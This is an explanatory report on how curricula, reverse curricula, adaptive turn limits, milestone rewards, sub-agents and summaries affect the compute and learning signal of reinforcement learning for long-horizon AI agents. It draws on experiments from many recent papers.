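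Each of these curves averages over many tasks, so none directly shows how many attempts a model needs at a particular task. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* interprets the hazard rate as the share of subtasks that an agent can't do, even after retrying and repairing its mistakes. If that is right, an agent may solve some long tasks nearly every time and others never. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence for this in METR's data. They reported that in 83% of sets of repeated runs at the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

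This helps developers who have plenty of tasks, because they can train the model on long tasks it sometimes solves and skip those it never solves. But this selection favours tasks that are easy for their length, so the model may get little practice at whatever makes other long tasks difficult.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard appear to decline when it doesn't. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one. It gets through the first hour 50% of the time and through two hours 41% of the time. The second hour looks much safer than the first only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that curves like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

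Zhao also tested whether making a task longer affects how well a model does the early steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to carry out a chain of multiplications and additions, using each result in the next step. It tried each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, but the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48.

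On Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So a longer task can lower reliability on each step as well as add steps. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, it made about as few errors as on the 24-step version of a chain. The experiment involved arithmetic and no tools, so it may not show how much length affects a coding agent, which can check its work and look up earlier results. But it does show that multiplying success rates from short tasks could overestimate the success rate on a long one.

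### Predicting large runs from small ones

A developer would ideally measure how the number of attempts grows in small runs and then extrapolate. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of prediction in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), using two video games, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They fitted trends to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and predicted how strong the agents would be with 10 and 100 times as much compute. Their predictions of how often one agent would outscore another were off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 11 at 10¹⁹.

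Progress in Craftax was less regular than the overall trend suggests. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this was because the agent was replacing one skill with another. It first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting, because the first level doesn't require it. Extra capacity was of little use during this change, while the smaller model could practise more with the same compute. They warn that a single scaling law may not hold in every environment.

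The same could happen as tasks get longer. A day-long software project may require planning and note-keeping that a half-hour bug fix doesn't, so a trend measured on short tasks could stop holding once tasks need those skills. The DeepMind study can't show at what length this would happen, because its agents learned from 16-step segments of play in every run.

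## Starting with short tasks and lengthening them

A curriculum lengthens the training tasks as the model becomes more reliable, which keeps the pass rate high enough for the model to learn. At 99% reliability per step, with no recovery from mistakes, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If training at this length halves the error rate to 0.5% per step, the developer can double the length to 200 steps and the agent will still succeed 37% of the time. If every later stage also halves the error rate, each doubling starts at the same pass rate, and an attempt can provide up to 0.95 bits of feedback. An agent that went straight to 800 steps at 99% reliability per step would succeed about once in 3,100 attempts.

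A curriculum mainly lowers the number of attempts, one of the four factors in RL compute, because fewer attempts go to tasks the model always fails. The early attempts are also shorter. An attempt at the final length takes as many tokens as it would without a curriculum, so total compute depends on how much training is needed at that length.

### Chaining short problems together

The example assumes that only reliability per step matters, so practice on short tasks fully prepares the model for long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *H1* with arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren. They made longer tasks by using the answer to one problem as a number in the next. In one chain of three problems, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and the amount its buyer still needs sets the number of pages in a letter. The model receives a reward only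 if the final answer is right.

Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If its chance of solving a problem didn't depend on the problem's place in a chain, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains. It actually solved 35% and 20%. The researchers therefore split reliability into two parts:

**s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)**

Here s_j is the probability that everything up to problem j is right, and p is the model's accuracy on a single problem. The depth-dependent reliability, σ_j, covers skills that matter only in a chain, such as keeping track of earlier answers. It is 1 for the first problem, and the published accuracies imply that σ₂ was only 0.51 before training.

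For a simplified version of this model, Motwani and colleagues proved that a curriculum needs far fewer attempts than training at full length. The strength of the learning signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. When training uses only chains of the full length H, the success rate shrinks exponentially with H, so each update needs exponentially more attempts. Under the curriculum, the model moves on only when it gets the newest problem right with probability 1 − ε. To solve the whole chain with probability c, it needs:

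**(1 − ε)^H ≥ c, or roughly ε = −ln(c) ÷ H**

The number of attempts per update is then proportional to 1/ε, and therefore to H. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance on each problem in the chain and the target for the whole chain is also 50%. Leaving out constant factors, a ten-problem chain needs about 1,000 attempts per update without a curriculum and about 15 with one. A twenty-problem chain needs about a million without a curriculum and about 29 with one.

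The compute needed for the curriculum still grows faster than the length of the task. Training up to length H takes H stages, each update needs a number of attempts proportional to H, and the attempts get longer as the task does. If every stage takes the same number of updates, total tokens grow with the cube of H, so doubling the final length would multiply compute by eight.

The proof assumes that the model masters each length before moving on and doesn't forget it. In the experiment, each stage instead had 200 updates, with 16 attempts at one chain per update, and the model moved on to three-problem chains when it could solve only 56% of two-problem ones. The table gives the percent accuracy on new chains. All four training methods used the same amount of compute.

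| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Only the curriculum clearly helped on chains of three or more problems. Most of the gain came from the depth-dependent part, since accuracy on single problems rose by just three points. By the formula, σ₂ rose from 0.51 to 0.79 and σ₄ from 0.40 to 0.60, while σ₃ and σ₅ hardly changed. The model's score on a much harder mathematics competition also rose, from 5.1% to 10.5%.

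The result for the random mix is hard to explain. According to the theory, mixing lengths should be slower than a curriculum by a factor of about H, but it shouldn't make the model worse than it was before training. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, so the result isn't good evidence against mixing lengths. The curriculum-trained model still failed on nine out of ten five-problem chains. The longest attempts could also be only twice as long as the shortest (1,536 tokens versus 768).

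### Step size and a possible ceiling

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell et al., 2026) covered a much wider range of lengths. Implicit reasoning happens within a single forward pass, without written intermediate steps. The researchers gave models a list of facts and rules and asked for the next step in a proof. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right path from a dead end. The curriculum raised the maximum lookahead each time accuracy reached 98%.

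Without a curriculum, a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 1.25 times as much compute to learn lookaheads of up to 96. At a lookahead of 128, training took 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the curriculum and 1.9 × 10²⁰ without it, a speed-up of 2.27 times. At 256, the model reached 98% accuracy with the curriculum but levelled off at about 45% without it.

Every example in this supervised training came with the right answer, so the curriculum can't have helped by preventing groups of attempts that all fail. It must have made the skill itself easier to learn, which is a second reason to expect curricula to save compute. This reason would apply even if a developer could get feedback from failed attempts.

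The size of the steps mattered a lot. When the researchers raised the maximum lookahead by 64 at a time, training stalled at 128, and with steps of 32 it stalled at 192. With steps of 8 or 16, it reached 256. With steps of 1, training never stalled but was slow, reaching only 145 with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer lengthening agent tasks would also have to choose a step size without knowing the right one in advance, and would spend compute on any runs that stalled.

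The limit in the title is a ceiling that Huang and colleagues inferred from the way progress slowed. They fitted this curve to the lookahead L that a model had reached after using compute C:

**L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k))**

L never exceeds L_max, however much compute training uses. In the Pythia models, the fitted L_max was 51 for 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached an L of 75 with about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. According to its fitted curve, reaching 80 would take more than three times as much compute.

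The fitted ceiling depended on more than model size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, from the newer Qwen3 family, had a ceiling of 324. When the researchers trained that model from random weights, its ceiling fell to 120, so the curriculum seems to build on what a model learned in pretraining.

A ceiling estimated by fitting a curve is weaker evidence than a measured one. The curve predicted later progress much better than an unlimited power law for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only somewhat better for Qwen3. A different curriculum might have a different ceiling. An agent can also write out intermediate steps, run a test or look something up instead of doing all its reasoning in one forward pass, so a limit on implicit reasoning doesn't necessarily limit the length of task it can learn.

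### Tasks that take half a day

Agents add another difficulty, because their early mistakes can change the situation they face later. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that keeps notes between conversations, so a wrong note can mislead it in every later conversation. They started with 8 conversations and moved to 16 and then 32, so that the agent learned to keep reliable notes before its mistakes could affect many later conversations.

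*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks. The researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes code for its method and runs the experiments, and another model scores the code against a detailed list of criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the researchers considered infeasible for reinforcement learning, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage of training, four in the second and six in the third.

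Stopping early works here because unfinished code can earn partial credit. If the agent had to pass a single test at the end, most two-hour attempts at a 12-hour task would score zero, and the agent would learn very little from the first stage. The time limits made all the attempts end at once, which overloaded the scoring model and left other machines idle. The researchers therefore began the next batch while scoring was still under way.

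The attempts were too long to fit in the model's context, so Liu and colleagues split each one into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the instructions and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by part of the agent's later work. This trajectory splitting lets a model train on attempts longer than its context, but the agent still has to generate the whole attempt. Splitting also adds some computation, because training processes the shared opening and the overlaps several times.

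Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, split in the same way. The table shows the agent's scores on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce.

| Training so far | PaperBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 | |
| + imitation of split attempts | 55.9 | 17.3 |
| + RL with a two-hour limit | 57.3 | 1.4 |
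| + RL with a four-hour limit | 58.7 | 1.4 |
| + RL with a six-hour limit | 62.6 | 3.9 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. It also made the agent more persistent, lengthening its average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Claude scored 69.8, so the agent was still learning from a stronger model.

The six-hour stage contributed more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. This suggests that longer rollouts helped, although the gain could also come from the extra training. No run in the comparison had a six-hour limit from the start, so we can't tell how much the gradual increase helped. On other benchmarks, the gains from reinforcement learning were small. The agent fixed 314 of 500 software issues, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7.

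### When to stop raising the limit

A schedule that keeps raising the turn limit can go past the point where longer attempts help. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30. Raising the limit further, to as many as 60 turns, gave about the same score but used more compute. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, scores levelled off at about 20 turns.

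The researchers therefore let the agent's own successes set the limit. They record how many turns recent successful attempts took, find the number that 90% of them stayed within, and add 10 turns of headroom. The limit then moves a tenth of the way towards this target at each update:

**new limit = 0.9 × old limit + 0.1 × (90th percentile + 10)**

If the limit is 50 turns and nine in ten successes took at most 22, the target is 32 and the next limit is 48.2. The limit can go down as well as up. The table compares the percentage of tasks completed with this method, two earlier schedules and two constant limits.

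| Limit on turns | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Always 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Raised in jumps (15, 20, 30, 50) | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Set by recent successes | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

Raising the limit in jumps did worse than either constant limit on BFCL with the smaller model, and worse than a constant 50 turns on AppWorld with the larger one. A schedule fixed in advance ends at 50 turns whether or not the tasks need them. On AppWorld, midway through training, the adaptive limit used 25% fewer tokens per update than a constant 50 turns. At the end, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most. It cut the total tokens needed to reach a 50% score by 28%.

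These savings come from not giving agents more turns than their tasks require. AppWorld tasks rarely need more than 30 turns, so the plateau is weak evidence about tasks that need 300. An adaptive limit could hold an agent back when tasks vary in length. If the agent succeeds only on the short ones, the limit will settle about 10 turns above their length and cut off attempts at the longer ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single limit may suit neither the easy nor the hard tasks, and that their estimate is unreliable when successes are rare.

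Raising a limit also doesn't lengthen attempts proportionally. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that researches questions involving images, and raised its limit from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7. With a limit of 75 turns from the start, the agent did no better at first and later got worse. The researchers take this as support for starting short, but in that run the agent was also learning to imitate a teacher model. Its scores also fell in a 25-turn run that included ten updates of the same imitation training, so the long limit may not have caused the decline.

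### Starting near the end

A reverse curriculum keeps the task the same but changes where the agent starts. The training software replays most of a successful attempt, and the agent only has to finish it. At first, the agent working on the date library might start with the bug already fixed and only have to run the tests and submit. Later it would have to fix the bug itself, and eventually it would start from the user's report.

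*Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of moving the starting point on BFCL. In the simplest, the model makes a group of 16 attempts from the same point in a task. If at least 12 succeed, the next group starts earlier in the task, and if no more than one succeeds, it starts later. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method cut the share of groups in which every attempt failed from 43% to 26% early in training, and from 23% to 13% at the end.

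The model then completed 59% of tasks without help, compared with 52% after ordinary training. When the same rule began at the start of the task instead of near the end, the model completed 55%. On two smaller models, the gains from starting near the end were 2.0 and 0.7 percentage points. A common alternative, replacing the failed groups with fresh attempts from the beginning, helped the largest model but made the two smaller ones worse.

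The best method allowed more starting points and favoured those where some past attempts had succeeded and others had failed. It beat ordinary training by 5.7 to 8.7 points across the three models. Choosing randomly among the same starting points also beat ordinary training on all three models, by 2.4 to 6.7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simply practising the later parts of a task, and less from the order of practice. Kim and colleagues tested each trained model three times but didn't repeat the training, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

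The saving per attempt is modest. GPU time fell by about 8% on BFCL and, with a related method, by 21% on AppWorld. The eight-FLOP rule may explain this. If an attempt starts 90% of the way through a long task, the agent writes a tenth as much, and all 16 attempts can share one reading of the replayed history. But updates account for six of the eight FLOP per token, and they normally process the full history again for every attempt. Total compute therefore falls by only about a fifth, unless the trainer can also share the history during updates.

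Practising along one successful route can also make an agent too dependent on it. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Depth Before Breadth* using WebShop, a simulated online shop. They ran the agent for a few steps from the same point eight times and counted how many different situations it ended up in. The average fell from 4.1 to 2.2 as they moved the starting point back. They then added a forward stage, in which the agent starts from the beginning and practises from wherever its own actions lead. The average rose to 6.7 before settling at 4.9.

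With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse stage alone gave a success rate of 68.8%. Adding the forward stage raised it to 74.7%, and giving separate credit to the opening and the continuation raised it to 80.2%. The standard group-comparison method scored 56.8%, although Du and colleagues took that figure from earlier work.

Reverse curricula need a successful attempt to replay and an environment that can return to any point in it. Both are easy to arrange in a simulated shop. For a week-long project that no agent has finished, a developer might use a record of a person's work, but the record would have to include every command in a form that software could rerun. If the project involved emailing people, the training software would have to simulate their replies.

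### What the last stage costs

Even a perfect curriculum has to pay for the attempts it makes at full length. Suppose training uses A attempts in total on a model with N active parameters, and a share f₁ of them have T₁ tokens, a share f₂ have T₂ tokens, and so on. Leaving out attention, the formula for RL compute becomes:

**RL compute = 8N × A × (f₁T₁ + f₂T₂ + …)**

The table applies this to attempts of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Each row has the same total number of attempts.

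| Share of attempts at 10,000 / 100,000 / 1 million tokens | Compute, compared with using only the longest | Share of compute at the longest length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One third each | 37% | 90% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 14% | 74% |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 2.8% | 36% |

Training on the same number of attempts at each length saves less than two thirds of the compute, and the longest attempts use nearly all of the rest. Large savings require the number of attempts to fall steeply as their length increases. The last row uses Cotra's decay model with q = 0.9 and three levels.

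The published curricula don't show such a fall. The next table estimates how much of each one's cost came from its longest stage.

| Study | Range of lengths | Training at the longest length | Cost at the longest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | 1 to 5 problems | 20% of updates | 25% of tokens, if attempts filled their limits |
| Tang and colleagues | 25 to 75 turns | 40% of updates | About 44% of the time spent generating attempts |
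| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 6 hours | Not reported | 50% of attempt time, if each stage had as many attempts |
| Huang and colleagues | Lookahead of 1 to 75 | Last 5 of 75 stages | 42% of FLOP |

The figure for Tang and colleagues assumes that updates in the second and third stages took equally long, because the paper gives one average for both. Generating attempts took 14.8 minutes per update in the first stage and 25.3 minutes after that. If all 25 updates had taken 25.3 minutes, total generation time would have been only 9% higher, so the short first stage saved little time directly and its value would have to come from better learning.

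In the first three studies, the researchers chose how much to train at each length, so the shares don't show how much was necessary. Their longest attempts were also only two or three times as long as their shortest. In the lookahead study, the model had to reach 98% accuracy before moving on, so the compute reflects what each stage required. Training to a maximum lookahead of 256 took 3.2 times as much compute in total as training to 128, so more than two thirds of the compute went to the second half of the range.

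In one experiment, Motwani and colleagues varied the mix of short and long examples. They repeated their curriculum with chains of up to four problems and trained each stage until accuracy stopped improving. With equal numbers of examples at each length, the model needed 150 updates on the longest chains and then solved 16.6% of them. With more short examples and fewer long ones, it needed only 70 updates on the longest chains and solved 16.1%. But it needed 305 more updates on shorter chains and used 24% more training tokens in total.

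The extra short updates used more compute than they saved because the short chains took nearly as much compute as the long ones. If the longest attempts had been a hundred times as long as the others, 305 extra short updates would have used about as much compute as three long ones and replaced 80. This is the best reason in these studies to think that developers could shift most training to short tasks. But it rests on a single small model and a narrow range of lengths, and short attempts may be a much worse substitute for attempts a hundred times as long.

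Total compute can't fall below what the last stage uses, however little the earlier stages need. Tang and colleagues made 5,120 attempts at their longest limit. The same number of million-token attempts on the example model with 100 billion active parameters would take 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ten-million-token attempts would take ten times as much. Both figures again exclude attention compute. A developer can avoid using this much compute only by ending the curriculum before it reaches full length, as Liu and colleagues did when they stopped at six hours for tasks that can take more than twelve. The agent then has to manage the remaining hours without having practised them in reinforcement learning.

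## Splitting long tasks and rewarding the parts

Subtask decomposition, or splitting a long task into parts, could make full-length attempts more informative or replace most of them with shorter ones.

Suppose a company wants to move its booking system from an old date library to a new one, which would take an engineer about a week. An agent has to find every use of the old library, plan the change, convert the code and the stored bookings, and switch over the live system. Say the work divides into 20 equal parts, a complete attempt takes 10 million tokens, and the agent gets each part right 80% of the time. The agent then completes the whole migration 1.2% of the time, so a single pass-or-fail score for the migration carries about 0.09 bits on average. Scoring the 20 parts separately could provide 14.4 bits. The compute per bit, leaving out attention, then falls from about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP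 to 6 × 10¹⁷ on the example model with 100 billion active parameters, a factor of about 160.

These numbers are invented and are based on the assumptions that the parts succeed or fail independently, that somebody can grade each one, and that combining 20 good parts produces a good migration.

### Scoring milestones

The simplest approach keeps the long attempt and adds rewards along the way. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. They found that existing agents had got stuck partway in 42–49% of their failed attempts.

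Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, wrote a list of milestones for each task and checked when successful attempts reached them. From these labels, a critic learned to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's reward for each step was:

**reward = outcome reward + α × (progress after the step − progress before it)**

If converting a module raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.45, the agent immediately gets 0.05α. Because the reward is for the change in progress, the loss from breaking the module and the gain from repairing it roughly cancel, so an agent can't earn more by doing both. For a stricter version of this rule, mathematicians have proved that the extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best. The proof doesn't cover the simplified version that Wang, Gooding and colleagues used, and success fell when they made α too large.

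The trained agent completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks, compared with 35.1% for an earlier method with the same model and training budget. Without the progress critic, the agent levelled off at about 35%. So milestones can help an agent learn more from a given number of attempts, though running Gemini also takes compute. In a validation set, though, 21% of the attempts that reached every milestone still failed the task, and 40% of the successful attempts missed at least one.

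*MileGPO* (2026) looks for situations that recur in an agent's successful attempts and traps that recur in its failures, so it doesn't need a stronger model. Some situations recur without marking any progress, so the method has to check each candidate before rewarding it. It needs successful attempts to learn from, which limits its use on a migration that the agent almost never finishes.

### When a critic's errors build up

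A critic can become less reliable as tasks get longer. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded behaviour without making new attempts. Many of these methods use temporal-difference learning, which trains a critic to match its own prediction one step later. Only the final step has an actual result to compare with, so an error near the end can spread to every earlier prediction.

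The researchers used four simulated robotics tasks, including rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They recorded up to a billion steps for each task, about 1,000 times as many as in standard datasets. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved results on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

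To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a critic that relies on a prediction after one step with one that first adds up the actual rewards over 64 steps. On a lock with 4,096 positions, using 64 steps shortens the chain of predictions from 4,096 to 64. The one-step critic had much larger errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and slower learning did little to help.

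Looking further ahead also improved results on many of the robotics tasks, with a network of the same size. On others, training two policies helped, one to choose a subgoal and one to choose the actions to reach it. No method made any progress on the cubes without this split. SHARSA, which combines the two changes, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master all of them.

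These findings apply only partly to language models. GRPO uses the actual final score, so it has no chain of predictions in which errors can build up, but it suffers from noise on long tasks. A language-model agent also makes new attempts during training, which can expose a critic's mistakes. Still, developers who add a critic to reduce the noise could see prediction errors build up. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained their web agent with one-step predictions alone, its success rate fell from about 31% to 25% early in training and then rose to only about 37%. Mixing in the actual results of attempts prevented the drop.

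The robotics results suggest that a training method can fail completely on a long task, and that changing the method can then help more than training on a thousand times as much data. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can remove information needed to identify the best policy. For example, two plans for the booking system might look equally good over the first day and differ only in how hard they make the final switch.

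### Lead agents and sub-agents

A language-model agent can hand parts of its task to other agents. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a lead agent that answers research questions by sending written briefs to sub-agents. Each sub-agent searches in its own context and returns a short report, which keeps the lead agent's history short. One question was about the number of extras in a 1980s cricket match that was described only by clues. The lead agent found five possible matches and gave each to a different sub-agent, with the same checklist. Their reports ruled out four.

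Developers can train the lead agent alone or together with its sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes training only the lead agent as the most common choice and the one that uses the least compute. *PARSER* (2026) does this for long documents, because an off-the-shelf model can already handle the reading. If frozen sub-agents process 80% of the tokens and are the same size as the lead agent, the average compute falls from 8 FLOP per parameter per token to 3.2, because their tokens aren't used for training. The drawback is that frozen sub-agents can't improve. Joint training avoids this, but the survey warns that it is unstable unless the trainer normalises the training signal for each agent.

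Wu, Liu and colleagues jointly trained one model to act as both lead agent and sub-agent. If every sub-agent shares the reward for a correct answer, training also reinforces misleading reports that the lead agent happened to overcome. They therefore had a larger model compare each report with the correct answer and label it helpful, neutral or harmful. They kept a sub-agent's training signal at or above zero if its report was helpful, and at or below zero if it was harmful. The table compares this method with three alternatives on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Sequential steps are tool calls that must happen one after another.

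| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Sequential steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| + RL on the lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| + joint RL, shared reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| + joint RL, labelled reports | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Reinforcement learning with labelled reports raised accuracy by one point over supervised fine-tuning, and the other two versions lowered it. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but the fall in sequential steps is much larger.

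Each update used 32 questions with four attempts at each. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters and used about 337,000 tokens per question in the final tests. If training attempts were as long as those in the final tests, 60 updates took about 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding attention and the judge. The judge has almost ten times as many active parameters as the model. Reading one report and its evidence could require about 4% as much compute as the entire attempt, and an attempt can involve up to 16 sub-agents.

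Sub-agents that work in parallel reduce time more than computation. With sub-agents, the original model used 331,000 tokens per question, slightly fewer than the trained model, and all of those tokens would count toward a compute cap.

### Short segments joined by summaries

An agent can also split its work over time. In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model works on a mathematics problem for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of up to about 2,000 tokens, and then starts again with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning, although no segment is longer than 16,000.

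For each training problem, the model runs three rounds to produce summaries. The trainer picks two of these summaries and has the model write eight new segments from each. Each segment gets a reward if its own final answer is right. The trainer also stores summaries, and in later passes through the problems the model continues from a stored one, so it can practise the tenth round without first generating the previous nine.

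Wu, Qu and colleagues compare the training cost with that of ordinary RL on one long attempt. They count only attention, the part of the computation that grows with the square of length. Let H be the length of a segment, T the number of segments the model should be able to use, K the group size, R the number of rounds that produce summaries, and S the number of summaries chosen. The compute per problem is then proportional to:

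**ordinary RL: K × (T × H)²**

**Reasoning Cache: (R + K × S) × H²**

T doesn't appear in the second formula. With the researchers' settings (K = 8, R = 3, S = 2), the bracket equals 19. The derivation adds R to K × S, but the paper's final ratio multiplies them. This appears to be a mistake, so the table uses the sum. The table's last column applies the same reasoning to the rest of the network, where computation grows only in proportion to length.

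| Total reasoning length | Saving if attention is all of the cost | Saving if attention is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 tokens | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 192,000 tokens | 61 times | 5 times |
| 512,000 tokens | 431 times | 13 times |

The true saving lies between the figures in the last two columns, and would be closer to the smaller figure in a model with efficient attention. This saving applies to each update. If the model needs practice at every round up to the last, training has to make more passes as T increases, because each pass extends the stored summaries by at most three rounds. Nobody trained the same model on single attempts of 192,000 tokens to see whether it would learn more from each attempt. The longest ordinary training run in the study used 32,000 tokens.

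The next table shows what percentage of problems each version of one 4-billion-parameter model solved. HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench are sets of competition mathematics problems, and FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology. With summaries, the models had 192,000 tokens on HMMT and 256,000 on the other two.

| Training and method of answering | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
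|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt of 16,000 tokens | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary RL, one attempt of 32,000 tokens | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Original model, with summaries | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary RL, with summaries | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache training, with summaries | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

On HMMT, nearly two thirds of the total gain came from using summaries without any new training. Training the model to use them improved results further on the mathematics problems, but on science it was hardly better than ordinary RL followed by answering with summaries. The trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a training segment. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, it also solved nearly 35% of the problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 20% for the original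 model.

The method depends on a short summary containing everything the next segment needs. Wu, Qu and colleagues expect this to fail on problems that require searching many possibilities, because the summary would have to list everything the model had tried. The model also has to use the summary well, and a specialised reasoning model sometimes did not use it. Training the model to write better summaries made the results worse, probably because a good summary received no reward when the next segment failed for other reasons.

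Scoring each segment on its own answer also assumes steady progress, since a segment that does useful groundwork but ends with a wrong answer gets no reward. In mathematics, the model can give an answer after every segment, but after the first day on the booking system there is no finished migration to test. A developer would need another way to score that day's work. KLong's partial credit for unfinished code is one option, but it requires a detailed list of criteria.

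### Training on the results of a long search

Expert iteration uses a slow search to train a fast policy. The policy suggests actions, the search explores where each one leads, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the action that led to the best result. The next search starts from the improved policy. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way. Cotra suggested applying the same idea to long decisions, such as whether to sell a company, by training a model on short steps of reasoning, combining many of them to reach a decision, and then training the model to imitate that decision directly.

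The search accounts for most of the compute. Suppose the example model compares 100 plans for the migration, using 10,000 tokens on each, and then trains on a 1,000-token write-up of the best one. Comparing the plans takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training on the write-up takes 6 × 10¹⁴, or 0.3% as much. If the model can then write equally good plans without searching, it can use its next search to look further ahead.

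This works well in board games because a program can simulate the moves exactly and the rules decide who won. But a search through 100 migration plans that doesn't carry them out may select one that fails in practice. A developer can instead run many attempts and train on the successful ones, as Golubev and colleagues did before reinforcement learning, but those attempts still require the compute of full-length rollouts.

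### Where splitting breaks down

Parts can pass their own tests and still not work together. One agent might make the booking form store times in London time, while another makes the reminder service expect universal time. Each module passes its tests, and the reminders are on time in winter, when the two times are the same. After the clocks change in March, every reminder is an hour late. Testing every combination of modules soon takes a lot of compute, since twenty modules have 190 possible pairs. A developer also has to foresee a mismatch to write a test for it.

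Training on separate parts also gives the agent cleaner starting points than it will have in practice. If every exercise begins with a correct half-finished migration, the agent never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, contrasts inspecting separate code files, which agents can do in parallel, with investigating logs, where one misread result can misdirect every later step. Garg suggests grading later work as if an earlier wrong answer were right. This separates new mistakes from the consequences of old ones, but the agent also needs some reward for going back to correct the original error.

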